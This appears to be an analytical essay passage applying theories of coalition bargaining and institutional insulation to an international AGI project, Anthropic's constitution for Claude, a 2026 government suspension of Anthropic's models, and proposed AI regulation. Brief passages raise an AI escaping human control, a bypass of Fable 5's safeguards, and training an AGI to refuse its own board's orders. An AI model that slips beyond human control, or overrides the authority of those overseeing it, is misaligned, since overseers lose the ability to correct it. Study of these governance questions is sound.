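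Sharing control among several governments protects against dictatorship, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others can resist it. This argument is cooperative, since each member accepts limits on itself in return for limits on the rest, much as Crown and Parliament did after 1688. Outsiders could also benefit, because they would probably fare worse under one dictator than under a group of democracies.

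One of Forethought's reasons for not including every country is that the United States would have to surrender much of its power to a global democracy and might prefer to go ahead alone. Knight's account fits this well. A country that can build AGI by itself has a high breakdown payoff, so the others have to offer terms it likes. Gruber's argument goes further, because some of the smaller democracies might wish that nobody would build AGI and join only because the Americans are building it regardless.

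Another reason is moral diversity, the range of values that would shape the long-term future. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding a coalition of several hundred million to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought concludes that the first step matters much more.

Moe would instead count how many outsiders become insiders. If the coalition represents 800 million people, extending it to everyone brings in 7.2 billion more, while going from a dictator to 100 million people brings in only 100 million. Both calculations are right. The ratio may be a sensible guide to how many moral views are heard, since the second hundred million people probably add fewer new ideas than the first, but it is a poor guide to how many people could have losses imposed on them.

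Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. This somewhat supports the worry that a global vote could lead to authoritarian rule. But people who favour a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to rule the world, and 31 per cent is still a large minority.

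### Fixed votes

The voting rule guards against a problem that existing constitutions hardly face. After AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly by creating digital citizens or by having robots raise children born from artificial wombs. If every person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control.

Suppose the project has two members, one with 300 million people and the other with 100 million. The larger has 75 per cent of the votes. If the smaller adds 300 million digital citizens, it will have a majority, with 400 million of the 700 million voters. The larger country will foresee this and start adding citizens too. Each gains by adding citizens whatever the other does, but if both grow at the same rate, their shares of the vote stay the same and the effort is wasted. Fixed vote shares end this race, so the cooperative account explains them well.

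Fixed voting shares also freeze the balance of power as it stood on the day of signing. If the country that starts out smaller reaches 400 million people through ordinary population growth and keeps 25 per cent of the votes, each of its citizens will have a quarter of the voting power of a citizen of the other country. Forethought acknowledges this tension. Moe would call the clause insulation, because it protects the founders from people who don't yet exist.

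The rules could give each country one vote instead of weighting votes. Forethought rejects this because it would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It adds that weighting would make the project more palatable to the Americans. Knight would again expect this, because a country that can walk away gets a voting rule it likes.

### When the charter expires

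Forethought wants the first charter to be temporary because designing a world government is very hard, and people will do it better after more thought and with help from AGI. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which also began under an interim agreement. A temporary charter looks like the opposite of insulation, since the founders give up the chance to make their rules permanent.

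But much depends on what happens if the members can't agree on a successor. Suppose control of the AGI is worth 100 in total and the charter gives 50 to the country that hosts the computers and 50 to the other members. Here are three possible defaults:

| If talks fail | Host gets | Other members get | Host's share under a new deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host keeps running the AGI | 60 | 5 | 60 to 95 |
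| The old charter continues | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The AGI shuts down | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 100 |

In the first case the host would benefit from letting the charter lapse, since the other members would then have to accept at most 40, down from 50. In the second case the expiry date changes nothing unless both sides gain from new terms, so a temporary charter could become permanent. An automatic shutdown would put the most pressure on both sides to agree, but the host might keep the machines running, which would return the members to the first case.

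Forethought proposes a binding agreement to renegotiate, but it is hard to see what would bind a coalition that no court or army can overrule. The smaller members would need leverage like Parliament's over the king after 1688. This could be a share of the computers or a key without which the AGI won't run.

### What outsiders can still threaten

Forethought wants to treat outsiders generously partly because they could be dangerous. A country afraid of a world government might steal the project's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. Benefits and assurances would make these actions less likely.

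This part of the proposal looks like one of the bargains that compensate losers, and it works only while outsiders can do harm. Suppose the project would lose 40 from sabotage today and 10 from providing the benefits it promises. It would then be willing to promise them. If superintelligence later lets it prevent any sabotage, it will still lose 10 by keeping the promise but nothing by breaking it. Outsiders can foresee this, so the promise may not reassure them when it matters most.

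Forming the coalition would also weaken the position of those outside it. Forethought notes that if a single country led the project, others could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips to get access to the model weights. A consortium could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. Bringing in more governments makes dictatorship inside the project less likely, but it reduces the bargaining power of those still outside.

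Outsiders would do better to get something early that the project can't take back. Copies of the AI would be the most valuable, but sharing them would give dangerous technology to governments that Forethought doesn't trust with formal power. The project could instead train the AGI to refuse any order to violate outsiders' sovereignty, including an order from its own board. No ruler has been able to back a promise in quite this way, with an army that would refuse to help break it. But the board would have to give up final authority over the AGI's instructions, and outsiders would need a way to check that it had.

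### How AI could change the theory's assumptions

In Moe's account, insulation makes a programme less effective because rigid instructions can't adapt. AI officials might change this. If the lake towns could staff their agency with AI inspectors that reliably pursued the founders' aims, they wouldn't have to write particular treatment plants into the law. The inspectors could approve a better plant when someone invented it and still refuse to excuse the hill towns. In de Figueiredo's model, groups that usually win insulate a programme only if it loses almost none of its value. AI staff might make that possible, so even these groups could start insulating their programmes.

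The rules a dominant coalition would write depend on whom the AI obeys. In Moe's account, winners want professional staff partly because professionals will resist a hostile legislature. An AI that follows the orders of whoever heads the agency would work as hard for the hill towns after an election as it had for the lake towns before the election. Obedient AI could therefore make it either easy or impossible to insulate the agency from future opponents, and a coalition that cared about the future would fight hardest over who may change the AI's instructions.

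AI could also weaken some of rulers' reasons for treating people well. Levi argues that governments seek willing compliance because forcing everyone is expensive, but AI inspectors and police might make force cheap. Olson's settled bandit leaves the villagers some grain so that they will keep planting, but he could take it all if machines did the planting.

A secure lead would change the theory's predictions further. A coalition that is sure of keeping power doesn't need a truce, because nobody will ever be able to retaliate, and it doesn't need to insulate its institutions either. Acemoglu and colleagues found that an elite that expects to rule forever builds an efficient state, so the coalition might govern through simple, flexible agencies without the clumsy safeguards that Moe found in Washington. That would mean less red tape, but the coalition would have left out the safeguards only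 because it feared nobody, and outsiders would depend entirely on its goodwill.

Real coalitions will probably be less secure than that. Their members can lose power to one another, which is why the fixed votes in Forethought's proposal matter. Rivals may also catch up. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

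No one can yet count on AI to obey. OpenAI's leaders warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A coalition that used such an AI as its staff would have to fear it.

### Rules that companies write for their own models

AI companies already write rules for how their models should behave. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall examines a document that the American company Anthropic calls a constitution for its model, Claude. In it, Anthropic sets out the values Claude should have and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

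Hall finds the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because one company drafts it, decides what it means, applies it and can change it whenever it likes. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but whose successors did not have to share his views.

As a first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal discussions. It could delay the release of a model by 90 days for an independent review, after a board vote or an employee petition. Much would depend on who appointed the members, as the argument over Israel's judges showed.

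The best reply to Hall is that Claude's users, unlike Frederick's subjects, can switch to an alternative. Knight's account therefore fits better than Moe's. Suppose Claude is worth 10 to a user and the best other model is worth 8. Anthropic can write its rules without consulting the user, but if they reduce Claude's value to the user by more than 2, the user will leave. Anthropic has the stronger position because losing one customer barely affects it, but users still do at least as well as they would without Claude.

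This protection depends on how good the alternatives are. If the best rival were worth 3, Anthropic could impose rules that made Claude worth up to 7 less to the user before the user would switch. Switching also doesn't help people who never used Claude. Someone whose bank loses money because a criminal misused the model never had a chance to refuse Anthropic's terms. These people are outsiders in Moe's sense, and they depend on a government to restrain the company.

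Hall considers the argument that restraining AI companies is the government's job, and replies that Anthropic could still submit to outside enforcement voluntarily. Hall also doubts that ordinary checks such as boards, lawsuits and regulation will be enough, and argues that stronger ones must be in place before a company's AI can outwit regulators, because it may be too late afterwards. This is persuasive if a company could get that far ahead. Forethought thinks a company is less likely to do so than a government-led project, because the company's government has more force and can monitor the company and take it over.

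Anthropic has since accepted part of what Hall wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly an employee's access. He wants them to judge whether its safety practices are adequate. That would let outsiders see what the company is doing, but Hall also wants them to be able to stop it for a while.

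### Anthropic meets public authority

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop Anthropic. On 10 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation under which the release of models that failed high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed". Two days later the government took similar action against two of Anthropic's models.

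According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5.21 in the afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it thought the weaknesses exposed were minor.

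The ban lasted less than three weeks. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 then became widely available, but that Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the government's request.

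A company can be among the leaders in AI and still be an outsider when the government makes a rule. Anthropic had not agreed to the order, which left it worse off than under the original status quo, when it was free to sell both models. It had about as much choice as the hill towns did. It switched off its best products within hours of receiving a letter, which is hard to reconcile with the view that today's AI companies are a dominant coalition.

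The order also fits Moe's view that presidents want direct control. A few days before that order, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had criticised Trump's new executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the scheme a de facto licensing system, although the administration had not yet published its framework. A president can easily set up such a system without Congress, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

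### Are AI companies writing the law?

In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would make companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test such models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's release or its training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes part of the plan as close to a licence to train.

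Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or secret. After June, it is easy to see why. Moe would not be surprised that a regulated company is asking for procedures, though people with no stake in the industry might want them too.

The cooperative account explains the rest in a straightforward way. Each company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but fear losing ground if it slows down alone. The lake towns were in the same position before the agency, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to go ahead with one and stop pretending that they needed permission. That is rather like telling each lake town that it is free to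 build a treatment plant. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Amodei thinks setting an example can achieve something without a law. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff sometimes rewards caution, though he evidently doesn't think that is enough.

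Sacks calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. He argues that the rules impose fixed costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Suppose tests and evaluators cost 20 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 40 billion, but 40 per cent for one that takes in 50 million. The large company might welcome the expense if it kept small rivals out of the market.

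The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if the law covers small companies, and Amodei's proposals are about frontier companies. Sacks had raised the issue of coverage in October, when he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that the bill would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and so would eventually cover many start-ups. This is a reasonable worry about a fixed threshold, because computing that only the largest companies can afford today may be cheap in a few years. A threshold that rises over time would solve this problem.

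People outside the administration share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company's support for regulation had brought such accusations before.

Several details are evidence against regulatory capture. A company trying to control its regulator would usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it followed the rules. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. The waiting period would also set back the leading company most, because it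 has the best model to use for research.

But Anthropic's position on state law has changed. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, the company asked for a "surgical" override that would leave states free to regulate anything outside the safety functions covered by federal law. Another frontier developer went further that month with a blueprint that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would write several states' AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating on their own. Capture explains that blueprint better than it explains Amodei's November plan.

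Investors did not seem alarmed by the plan. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after its release. If investors expected the law to hold back Anthropic's competitors, that would support Sacks. But they may simply have thought that the law wouldn't pass, or that the company's own measures would do little to hold it back. Anthropic had promised to wait only 14 days before using a new model for research, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that putting off the training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

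The companies also don't control the people who would have to pass the law. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats will take over both chambers in January, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that any bill still has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. In Moe's terms, the companies are interest groups that are trying to join an enacting coalition and haven't yet succeeded.

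They may also fear what later winners will do. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which opposes the bill, says it would bring comprehensive government control over AI. A company that expected people like Sanders and Casar to gain power might accept a moderate law now to try to prevent a harsher one later. If that were Anthropic's aim, however, a law that lets every state go further would be a strange way to pursue it.

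### What evidence would tell these readings apart

The text of a law will provide some of the evidence. The capture reading would gain support if Anthropic still backed a final bill that covered small developers, overrode state safety laws and protected companies that complied. It would also help to know who asked for each clause, as the record shows for OSHA. If the company kept supporting the bill after losing those protections, the cooperative reading would be more plausible.

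The companies' behaviour as they gain or lose ground would be even more informative. A company that wants rivals to restrain one another should support a waiting period both when it is ahead and when it is behind. One that supports the rule only while trailing probably wants time to catch up. Knight's account predicts that the terms will depend on what each side expects if there is no agreement, so if the new Congress makes a harsh law more likely, companies should accept conditions they refused in 2026.

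If a company's rules for its own model become less favourable to users as rivals drop out and users have fewer alternatives, then bargaining power had been protecting them. If the rules stay the same, the company's stated values, or a body like Hall's board, may be part of the reason.

An international AGI project would be harder to judge. The cooperative account would require evidence that outsiders preferred that the project exist, not just that they accepted its benefits once it did. If those benefits shrank as outsiders lost the ability to retaliate, Knight's account would explain the change. Moe's would explain it if the project then began to take things from them. But by the time outsiders saw the benefits shrink, they could do little about it, so they would have to judge the project beforehand by whether it gave them anything it could not later take back.
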